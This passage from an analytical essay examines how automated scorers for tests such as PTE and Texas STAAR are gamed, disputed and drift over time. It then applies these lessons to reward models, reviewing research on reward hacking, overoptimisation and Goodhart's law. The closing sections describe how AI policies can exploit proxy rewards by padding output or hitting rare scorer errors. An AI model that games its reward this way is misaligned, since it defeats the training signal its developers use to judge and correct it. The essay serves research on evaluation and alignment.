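Because a flag meant an automatic zero, Pearson set the threshold high, which left many doubtful cases unflagged. Hughes and Clesham set out a plan to add human judgment in 2024. A person would score the content of every answer in the two speaking tasks, alongside the program. The person would also see the gaming score as one of three labels: significant evidence of gaming, some evidence, or little to no evidence. If the two content scores differed, a senior rater would decide.

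In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham conclude that the change wouldn't affect candidates who don't rely on memorised answers. The trial is weaker evidence about candidates who do, because its raters didn't see the labels and people in a field test probably had less reason to recite templates. Scores could also change a lot for a small group without lowering the correlation much.

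The labels should help raters who have never seen a given template, but they make the raters less independent of the detector. Pearson plans to use the raters' decisions to improve the detector, so if raters tend to follow the labels, the detector will be trained partly on its own mistakes. Hiding the labels on a random sample of answers would show how often raters are following them.

Pearson (2025) announced further changes from 7 August 2025. AI would work "alongside human experts" to find copied or unoriginal answers, although the test would remain mainly AI-scored. Pearson doesn't specify which tasks the experts review. It also added two speaking tasks, responding to an everyday situation and summarising a group discussion.

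A memorised answer should be less useful in these tasks, particularly the second, where a good summary depends on what the speakers said. Hughes and Clesham still expect motivated candidates to learn to game new tasks in time. One of Barrow's interviewees already thought the group discussion task required as few pauses as possible, so the belief that fluency comes first had carried over to it.

### Requests for rescoring in Texas

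The dispute in Texas is about accuracy, not gaming. Pupils take the STAAR reading tests from third grade into high school, and the results largely determine the A–F ratings of schools and districts. In December 2023 the state began using an automated engine to score written answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer written in English, then people rescore at least a quarter of them, and their scores replace the engine's.

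School superintendents soon complained about the number of zeros. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that between 45% and 50% of pupils there were scoring zero, depending on the grade. State officials gave other explanations for low scores in the first round, including the large number of pupils retaking the test.

Schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests for reading tests, and *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) gives the number of changes by July 2025.

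| Spring tests | Requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by July |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 |

Rescoring can raise a score but not lower it, and a district pays the $50 fee only if the score stays the same. At one Dallas high school, rescoring changed seven pupils' English results from fail to pass. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six schools moved up a letter grade after the Arlington district won its appeal.

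The growth in requests doesn't show that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had been telling each other about rescoring. The share of requests that succeeded fell from about 28% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, with only about 17 more corrections for every 100 additional requests. One would expect this if districts had submitted their strongest cases first.

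Many scores would rise when essays were marked again, even if people had done all the marking. In the state's 2024 data, two people gave different marks on a criterion for 26% to 40% of essays, depending on the grade and criterion. If the second mark is higher in half of those cases, 13–20% of essays chosen at random would gain on that criterion. Districts don't choose essays at random, so a 21% success rate isn't evidence of a fault in the engine.

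The third-grade results in 2025 are harder to explain this way. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of rescored third-grade tests gained points.

One possible cause is that the engine gives some essays zero without a person checking them. In 2024 it did this for essays of eight words or fewer and for essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the question or reading passage. About 15% of third-grade essays fell under one of these two rules. Most of the very short essays presumably deserved zero, but a young pupil who quoted heavily from the passage might have deserved some credit. Knowing how many of the successful requests involved automatic zeros would help test this explanation.

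### What the split between human and machine scores can show

Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had assigned 58% and people 42%. People review about a quarter of all scores, so a human score was about 2.2 times as likely to be raised as a machine score.

People score the harder answers, so this doesn't show that the engine is more accurate. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that people scored 28% of 9.7 million answers. Of these, 58% went to people because the engine had low confidence in its score, 8% because something about the answer looked unusual, and 34% as a random selection. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two marks, where a second person could easily disagree with the first.

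The split also depends on which scores districts chose to dispute. The published reports leave out the number of requests for each kind of score, which is needed to calculate each kind's success rate. The table shows how much this matters, assuming each request concerned one score.

| Share of requests about machine scores | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
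| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The same 58% could therefore mean that, compared with disputed human scores, disputed machine scores were more likely, equally likely or much less likely to rise. Even the correct row would apply only to disputed scores.

State officials emphasise how few scores changed. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, puts the changes at less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. That isn't an error rate either. If pupils wrote about as many answers as in 2024, the requests covered only about 0.7% of them, so the figure could have been no higher than that even if every request had succeeded.

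The random selection is much better evidence, because people scored those answers without seeing the engine's marks. On short answers in 2024, the engine matched the final human score 87% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 85% of the time. The comparison favours the engine a little, because an expert had settled disagreements in the final human scores and the developers had retrained the engine on part of the same sample. But the engine's average marks were close to the human averages on almost every question, so it wasn't generally harsh.

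The engine and the human raters still differed by at least two points, on scales of 0 to 4 or 0 to 6, on 7–13% of essays, depending on the grade and criterion. The comparison also leaves out the automatic zeros, which went to about one essay in ten, so the best evidence for the engine doesn't cover some of the zeros that superintendents were complaining about.

A Texas court ruled for the state in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of a single rescore, but the state could learn more by having several people mark a random sample of disputed, undisputed and automatically zeroed answers, without telling them the original scores or which answers a school had challenged.

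In a separate review in 2026 that did not involve the engine, Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The original scoring rules had been too strict on questions that asked for a number, a word or a phrase. An official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first".

### Massachusetts, Australia and Edgenuity

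In a clearer failure, Massachusetts corrected the scores of about 1,400 essays in 2025 after a teacher noticed that some pupils' automated marks didn't fit what they had written. Australia avoided such disputes by dropping a plan to have computers mark the writing section of NAPLAN, the national school test. Its education ministers made that decision in January 2018, a few months after Perelman criticised the plan in a report for a teachers' union.

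The simplest case of gaming comes from Edgenuity, an online teaching platform used by American schools. In September 2020, The Verge reported that a seventh-grade pupil, whose first mark was 50 out of 100, was getting full marks on short history answers by writing two sentences and adding a list of relevant keywords. Edgenuity returned each mark instantly, so he and his mother could soon work out what earned marks. A PTE candidate pays for every attempt and typically waits up to two days for the result, which helps explain why candidates rely on coaches.

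## How automated scores shift over time

The meaning of a score can change even when nobody tries to exploit the scorer. Test designers call this drift, and automated scoring was once promoted as free of it. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, notes that human raters may apply different standards from one month to the next, whereas an engine gives the same essay the same score every time. A replacement engine can score that essay differently. Even if the engine stays the same, the meaning of its scores can drift because the raters it learned from, the people writing the essays and the institutions interpreting the scores all change.

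### Changes in human marking

A scoring engine fitted to last year's human marks reproduces last year's standard. If raters have since become harsher, the engine will seem too generous even though its scoring hasn't changed. Refitting it to recent marks removes the mismatch but copies the new standard, whether or not that standard is better.

Drift among trained raters can be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes marking across several rounds of the same tests. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on pupils' final scores was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company sells test marking, so it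 has an interest in this result. Opposite shifts partly cancel in a total, so marks for a single trait may have moved more.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed people marking a Californian examination essay over five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the average. Drift like this barely changes the average mark, but it makes raters agree more with each other, which raises one of the benchmarks a scoring engine has to meet.

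### The 2014 and 2016 versions of e-rater

Cahill and colleagues ran two versions of e-rater on the same BABEL essays, more than 21,000 for each of five tasks, so any difference in scores comes from the engine. The 2014 version gave mostly 4s and 5s. The 2016 version, which added a measure of coherence, gave lower scores on only some tasks. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic comparing BABEL and real essays on the coherence measure, where 1 again means no overlap.

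| Task | Change in BABEL scores, 2014 to 2016 | Separation on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admission, opinion essay | Lower, with many more 3s | 0.59 |
| Graduate admission, critique of an argument | Lower, with many more 3s | 0.22 |
| Teacher training, opinion essay | Minor | 0.57 |
| English proficiency, opinion essay | Lower, with many more 3s | 0.41 |
| English proficiency, summary of two sources | None | 0.88 |

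Scores didn't change on the task where the coherence measure best separated the two kinds of essay. One possible reason is that the separation statistic doesn't show which kind was measured as more coherent. The coherence measure relies partly on transition words, which BABEL supplies, so nonsense may sometimes have counted as more coherent than real writing. E-rater also has a separate scoring model for each task, so the same feature can have different weights on different tasks.

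The comparison can't show whether honest candidates' scores moved too. ETS normally rescales the engine's scores to match the human raters' average, which would keep the overall average steady even if particular kinds of essay gained or lost marks.

### Essays written by language models

The writers can change while the scoring engine stays the same. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE questions. GRE raters and e-rater both marked the essays from 0 to 6, and the raters didn't know that any of them came from AI. The table shows average marks for half of the models.

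| Model | Human raters | E-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater's average score was higher than the human average for all ten models. The gap was largest for the oldest Llama model, where people gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less and e-rater gave 78.5% of its essays a 4 or more. But e-rater and people ranked the models in the same order except for swapping the top two, so a check on rankings alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

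Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's features are sufficient for scoring human essays, but that AI essays combine nearly faultless language with shallow content. People who write accurate, varied prose usually also have more to say, so an engine can score their essays adequately by measuring mostly the prose. This correlation is weaker in AI essays. A reward model has a similar problem when the policy's output moves away from the reward model's training examples.

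The experiment measures how e-rater would score such essays, not how many candidates submit them. GRE candidates can't use a chatbot during the test, but they can memorise AI-written passages or pick up habits from them. If they do, the average e-rater score could rise without any improvement in their writing.

### Australia's new PTE thresholds

An institution can also change how it interprets a score. Australia sorts visa applicants into levels of English, and on 7 August 2025 it changed the PTE scores needed for each level. Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic* lists the old and new thresholds.

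| Threshold | Vocational | Competent | Proficient | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, every skill | 36 | 50 | 65 | 79 |
| New, listening | 33 | 47 | 58 | 69 |
| New, reading | 36 | 48 | 59 | 70 |
| New, speaking | 24 | 54 | 76 | 88 |
| New, writing | 29 | 51 | 69 | 85 |

Superior English now requires 88 in speaking instead of 79. Other changes in the table make it less clear that the machine had been giving inflated speaking scores. At the vocational level, the speaking threshold fell by 12 points, which general inflation would not explain. At the superior level, the reading threshold fell by nine points, which by the same reasoning would imply that reading scores had been too low, although most reading questions have fixed answers.

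The old rule required the same score in all four skills, as if 79 were equally hard to reach in each. The new rule sets a separate threshold for each skill to match an outside standard. IDP's *New English requirements for Australian visas 2025* lists the thresholds beside bands in IELTS, a rival test in which a person marks speaking, and the competent level corresponds to a 6. If strong speakers get high marks more easily on PTE than on IELTS, Australia would need a higher PTE threshold to keep the two equivalent. That difference could come from gaming or a shortcut in the scorer, but also from different tasks or a different spread of marks.

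Australia revised its thresholds for TOEFL iBT, C1 Advanced and OET on the same day as those for PTE, according to VisaEnvoy's *New English language tests and requirements*. The aim was to make scores on different tests represent equivalent levels of English, according to USAfrica's *Australia updates English test and score requirements for visa applicants* (2025). Pearson was changing PTE at around the same time, so the old and new thresholds apply to slightly different versions of the test. In Pearson's study of 1,522 people, almost 90% would have stayed at the same level or moved up.

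Human raters could test for inflation directly by marking PTE recordings from several years without knowing the dates or the machine scores. If answers with a machine score of 79 got steadily lower human marks in later years, that would show the speaking scores had become inflated.

### How testing programmes check for drift

Casabianca and colleagues recommend that testing programmes keep collecting human marks on new answers and have the automated scorer mark the same set of old answers, called anchors, in every scoring period. Programmes can also ask people to mark the anchors again. Together, these checks help to separate the causes of drift.

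| What changed | Engine's average minus human average, new answers | Engine's marks on anchors | New human marks on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters became harsher | Rises | Same | Lower |
| A new engine replaced the old one | May change | May change | Same |
| Writers supply more of what the engine overvalues | Rises | Same | Same |

Anchors alone can't detect a change in the candidates, because the anchors never change. Casabianca and colleagues advise replacing anchors when they no longer represent the candidates, and checking groups of candidates separately. None of these checks shows whether a score still matches an outside standard. Finding that out requires the same people to take both the scored test and the outside one.

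Rescoring anchor essays can suggest drift where there is none, a problem that Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) examine in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Suppose that essays marked 6 in 2024 got an average of 5.4 from a second rater that year, because some of the 6s were lucky. If raters in 2026 also give them an average of 5.4, the standard hasn't changed, but comparing the new marks with the original 6s shows a fall of 0.6. Low-scoring essays tend to rise for the same reason, so the overall result depends on how many essays of each kind the programme chose. Donoghue and Sgammato instead compare the new marks with second marks from the original year, separately for each original score. In their simulations, the usual comparison was unreliable, and theirs had good power to detect real drift.

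### Language-model graders on repeated runs

E-rater gives the same essay the same score every time unless someone changes the engine. A language model may give it different scores, because its output is usually partly random. Setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero doesn't always remove the variation. Casabianca and colleagues found that a Llama model trained for the task was perfectly consistent at that setting, but GPT-4 wasn't.

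*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of grading 435 exam scripts four times each against 28 yes-or-no criteria. Only 49% of the scripts got the same total every time, but 94.7% got the same pass or fail result. The 23 scripts that passed in some gradings and failed in others averaged 19.88 out of 40 against a pass mark of 20, so small variations mattered mainly to students on the borderline.

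A newer model can score less consistently than an older one. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only three. One student's total from GPT-5 varied by five points.

A model's mark can also depend on what it graded earlier in the same chat. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found significantly different marks when a model graded software engineering coursework in one continuing chat instead of separate ones. ChatGPT's marks for bioscience essays were highest when it graded them in a single chat. Grading each piece of work in a new chat avoids this problem.

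A clear marking scheme may improve the consistency of automated scores more than a lower temperature does. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) used GPT-4o to mark 20 handwritten physics answers. A detailed checklist improved consistency, while temperature had little effect.

Teachers can average several runs of a model to get a steadier mark, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because a model that marks too harshly will still do so on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variation in marks, and differences between runs accounted for 7.8%.

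### Language-model graders after an update

Sunkavalli also compared successive models on the same essays, which carry marks from 0 to 1,000.

| Replacement | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they were not all in the same direction. Sunkavalli used the models through an online service, so changes to the service may have contributed. Rescoring 20 anchor essays would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

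An update can do more than make a grader harsher or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score as

s = g(w · z + b)

where z is a list of assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w the weight on each, b a constant and g a rule that converts the result to the marking scale. If only b changes, all the work moves in the same direction and a simple adjustment can correct the scores. If w changes, some pieces of work swap places, and someone has to score them again. If g becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score and no adjustment can recover the differences.

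Zhang and Yang tested how three updates to downloadable models changed the scores they gave to machine-learning research proposals. They fixed the exact model files, so a hosting company couldn't have changed the models unnoticed. One update mainly made the judge more lenient, and another shifted scores in no clear overall direction. After the third, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The new version still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, and rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in its scores. Updates don't reliably improve accuracy either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a series of upgrades in two model families and found a robust accuracy gain from only one, a move from a very small model to a larger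 one.

The largest shifts are in scores of conference papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Running the same model again changed the verdict on at most five of about 24 papers. Rankings changed much less than ratings. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

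Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't bring their acceptance rates close to that figure. With that instruction, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 only 12%, while human reviewers favoured accepting 31%. Part of the difference came from the written critiques. When Guo removed the scores and swapped critiques between versions, those by Opus 5.5 lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points on average. After a neutral rewrite, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses against the papers and found most of them supported for both versions, so the newer version was mostly finding more faults, not inventing them. The review form has no rule for how many faults should lead to rejection.

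### What studies over time can show

A validation compares one version of a scorer with one set of human marks on one set of answers. Suppose a school used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark essays one year and 4.6 the next. On Sunkavalli's essays, the two versions correlated with human marks at 0.51 and 0.53, so checking each version's correlation would not reveal the change in scoring. But the average mark would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of human marks, even if the pupils wrote just as well. Sunkavalli estimates that adjusting each version to human marks on 100 essays would remove the false decline, usually to within 13 points.

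Studies over time can also show how people respond to a scorer. For example, PTE candidates moved to new templates after Pearson released its detector, and a validation done before the release could not have included those templates.

Even several years of results can be hard to interpret if several things change at once. In August 2025, PTE gained new speaking tasks and more human review just as Australia changed its thresholds. If the share of candidates reaching the superior level later rose or fell, we couldn't tell from that alone which change was responsible. Pearson could isolate the effect of its scoring changes by rescoring recordings from before August 2025 with the new procedure and comparing the results with the original scores.

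## Why scorers fail this way, and what that predicts for reward models

Automated scorers have given padding, memorised templates and nonsense higher marks than expert raters did. Different organisations built these scorers by different methods over several decades, so the failures probably have a common cause.

### Two threats to validity

The ETS psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to the validity of a test score, and his *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (1996) applied them to language examinations. Construct underrepresentation means that a test captures too little of what it is meant to measure. For example, the band-audition networks that received only pitch over time had no direct measure of tone. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, such as whether a candidate has memorised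 a template.

An automated scorer that misses part of what it should measure tends to measure something else instead. If a program can't judge an argument, the fitting procedure relies on other features that correlate with good marks.

Developers can check for both threats more easily if they chose the features themselves. For a feature-based engine, Casabianca and colleagues ask developers to document how the features connect to the marking scheme. For a language model, they ask for a record of the prompts, examples and tuning, which is much weaker evidence of what the score measures. They also suggest combining several AI scorers to cover more of the construct when there are no human marks. This would help if the scorers missed different parts of the construct, but the three models that marked British psychology assignments agreed with each other more than with the human markers.

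### A scorer that rewards padding

A small example shows how an accurate scorer can reward padding. Suppose that essay quality and length each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6, and that experts mark quality exactly. The scorer has only the essay's length and a noisy reading of its quality, which equals the true quality plus random error with a variance of 1.

The best linear scorer leaves no error that either input could still predict. If w is the weight on the reading and v the weight on length, this requires

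2w + 0.6v = 1

0.6w + v = 0.6

The solution is

mark = 0.39 × reading + 0.37 × length

The scorer gives length almost as much weight as the reading, although the experts give it none. This isn't a fitting error, because among honest essays length provides information about quality that the noisy reading misses. The scorer's correlation with the experts is 0.78 with both inputs and would be 0.71 with the reading alone, so a developer who chose between the two scorers by their agreement with the experts would choose the one that rewards length.

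Suppose a candidate pads an essay by two standard deviations of length and its quality falls by one standard deviation. The automated mark rises by 0.34 (0.366 × 2 − 0.390 × 1), while an expert's mark would fall by 1. Padding raises the automated mark as long as each standard deviation of extra length lowers quality by less than 0.94 standard deviations.

The scorer's marks correlate with length at 0.77, compared with 0.6 for the experts' marks. This excess follows from a general rule for any least-squares scorer that can make full use of a proxy:

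correlation of scorer with proxy = (correlation of experts with proxy) / (correlation of scorer with experts)

Here that is 0.6/0.78. Agreement is always below 1 in practice, so the scores from a scorer fitted this way will correlate more strongly with the proxy than experts' scores do. The correlations Gao and colleagues published for spoken English fit the rule well, though they are rank correlations and the rule is for ordinary ones.

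| Scorer and proxy | Examiners with proxy | Scorer with examiners | Scorer with proxy, by the rule | Scorer with proxy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based, number of words | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Text-based, number of different words | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Audio-based, speaking time | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Prompted language model, number of words | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

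The rule doesn't apply to the language model in the last row, which had no training on examiners' marks.

The rule also makes such an excess weaker evidence of a fault. Examiners make random errors, which weaken the correlation between their marks and length. A program that measured candidates' true ability perfectly would therefore correlate with length more strongly than the marks do, and would fit the same formula. Correlations alone can't distinguish a faulty program from an accurate one, but scoring artificially lengthened answers could.

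### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

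In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that the law covers, which they called regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall when a proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise:

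expected gain in true reward = (gain in proxy) × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is real. The true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise can't explain why more training sometimes makes output worse.

Padding is a case of causal Goodhart. In the example above, if everything is normally distributed, honest essays with a mark of 1 have an average quality of 1, so choosing the highest-marked honest essays would work well. Length is correlated with quality in these essays because good writers have more to say. But length doesn't cause quality, so a writer who pads an essay raises its mark without improving it.

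In extremal Goodhart, a proxy reaches values where its usual relation to quality no longer holds, as vocabulary did in BABEL's essays. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this is the main reason true reward eventually fell in their experiments. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as PTE coaches do. In 2022, Gao and his colleagues didn't expect their own models to be capable of this.

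*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with true reward on the starting policy's output, but optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. An essay scorer validated on good-faith responses faces the same problem when candidates start tailoring their essays to it.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

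Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's average reward. An unhackable proxy may miss a difference between two policies but never reverses one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen clean, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms.

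That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 to the owner and also scores 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When policies may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because mixing two policies can give any reward between theirs. Suppose the best policy gets 1 on both measures and the worst gets 0 on both, while a third policy has a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0.7. Using the best policy 55% of the time and the worst 45% gives 0.55 on both measures. Moving from this mixture to the third policy raises the proxy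 reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The negative result applies to language models because they choose words by probability. It rules out only a guarantee that a proxy is unhackable. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never reach either policy. The paper concedes that this definition is arguably too strict and that hackable proxies often do no harm, yet it also concludes that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem doesn't support that conclusion without evidence about which policies training reaches.

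*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formally models the problem of measuring too little. In the model, a person values several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot maximises a proxy that omits at least one of them. If the robot settles on a final state, the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values, because any resources spent on them could have raised the proxy instead.

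Suppose an essay's value is the sum of its scores for grammar, vocabulary, argument and originality, and limited effort keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best essay scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A writer rewarded only for grammar and vocabulary would score about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14. The loss is limited here because no score can fall below zero. If an omitted attribute can become arbitrarily bad, then the total can too, under the paper's assumptions. Updating the proxy as conditions change can prevent this.

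### An examination candidate and a policy

These arguments concern what could go wrong. How badly it does go wrong depends on how thoroughly a person or training process searches for high scores. A policy's situation differs from a candidate's in several ways.

| | Examination candidate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Graded attempts | A few, usually paid for | Thousands or more |
| Knowledge of the scorer | Published features, coaching and rumour | No description, but a score for every output |
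| Memory and time | A memorised template and perhaps half an hour | Habits stored in the model and available for every output |
| Human appeal | Sometimes available | Usually none for a single output |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a reward model choose the best of up to 60,000 outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 60,000 is about 4.3. Sampling more outputs therefore raises the best score slowly. Reinforcement learning gains more per output, because each high-scoring output makes similar ones more likely, and the next round samples from the updated model.

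Candidates' limited memory and time protect examinations more than any flag does. No candidate can write like BABEL for half an hour, but a policy can write that way in every sentence of every output, so a trick that is impractical in an examination may work well in training.

The policy does have one disadvantage, because training can reinforce only what it sometimes produces, whereas a coach can teach a candidate something the candidate would never have tried. The Cambridge researchers found their six-word phrase by deliberate search, and an ordinary policy might never produce such a phrase. Policies are therefore more likely to exploit a reward model by exaggerating ordinary habits, such as writing at length, than by producing strange strings of words.

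Training with a reward model has no appeals process, which matters mainly when the model scores good work too low. Nobody appeals against a mark that is too high, so appeals do little to stop gaming, but they can raise a mark that a program set too low. If a reward model undervalues an unusual but excellent story, training makes such stories rarer, and soon there may be none left for a person to notice.

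### Reasons the comparison may fail

Modern judges can follow an argument or a plot, which e-rater could not. In the worked example, this corresponds to less noise in the measurement of quality. The last column shows how much the mark changes under the same padding as before, which adds two standard deviations of length and lowers quality by one.

| Variance of noise | Weight on reading | Weight on length | Agreement with experts | Effect of padding |
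|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.78 | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.91 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.96 | −0.70 |

As a scorer gets better at reading, padding that damages the work stops raising the score well before the reading is perfect, though harmless padding still raises it somewhat in every row. This is a good reason to expect crude gaming to be less common with modern judges. It applies less to creative work, where experts disagree and agreement of 0.85 is rare. Gao and colleagues found some bias towards long answers in their prompted language model, so better reading doesn't remove the problem entirely.

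Developers can also retrain a reward model on the policy's latest output. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller ones to imitate it, with fresh comparisons in each round. The gap between the small models' scores and the large model's narrowed, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and a small gap remained after four. The best method kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

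A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton also implies diminishing returns from adding rounds of training. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds adds a benefit proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. More rounds don't reduce the shortfall caused by ordinary noise.

The possibility of retraining is still a strong objection to the comparison, since an examination board can't return its candidates to their original state. But the simulated judge was right by definition, whereas human judges may overvalue long or ornate writing. If they do, new judgments will train the reward model to overvalue it too.

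The penalty for straying from the starting model is another defence. In theory, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It therefore favours high-scoring examples of what the model already writes. Suppose the starting model's essays follow the worked example, with a noise variance of 1, and β is 1. Average quality then rises by 0.61 and average length by 0.60. Training on the experts' marks would add the same length but raise quality by 1. Here the penalty stops the policy from lowering quality to add length, because longer essays from the starting model are usually better.

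This protection depends on how rare the reward model's largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit if the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are more common, some policies can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and writing no better than it does.

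Suppose one output in a million gets a reward of a million by mistake. A model that produced it once in 10,000 outputs would raise its average reward by about 100 and incur a penalty of less than 0.001 × β. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly shows that the size of rare errors determines whether over-optimising is useless or harmful.

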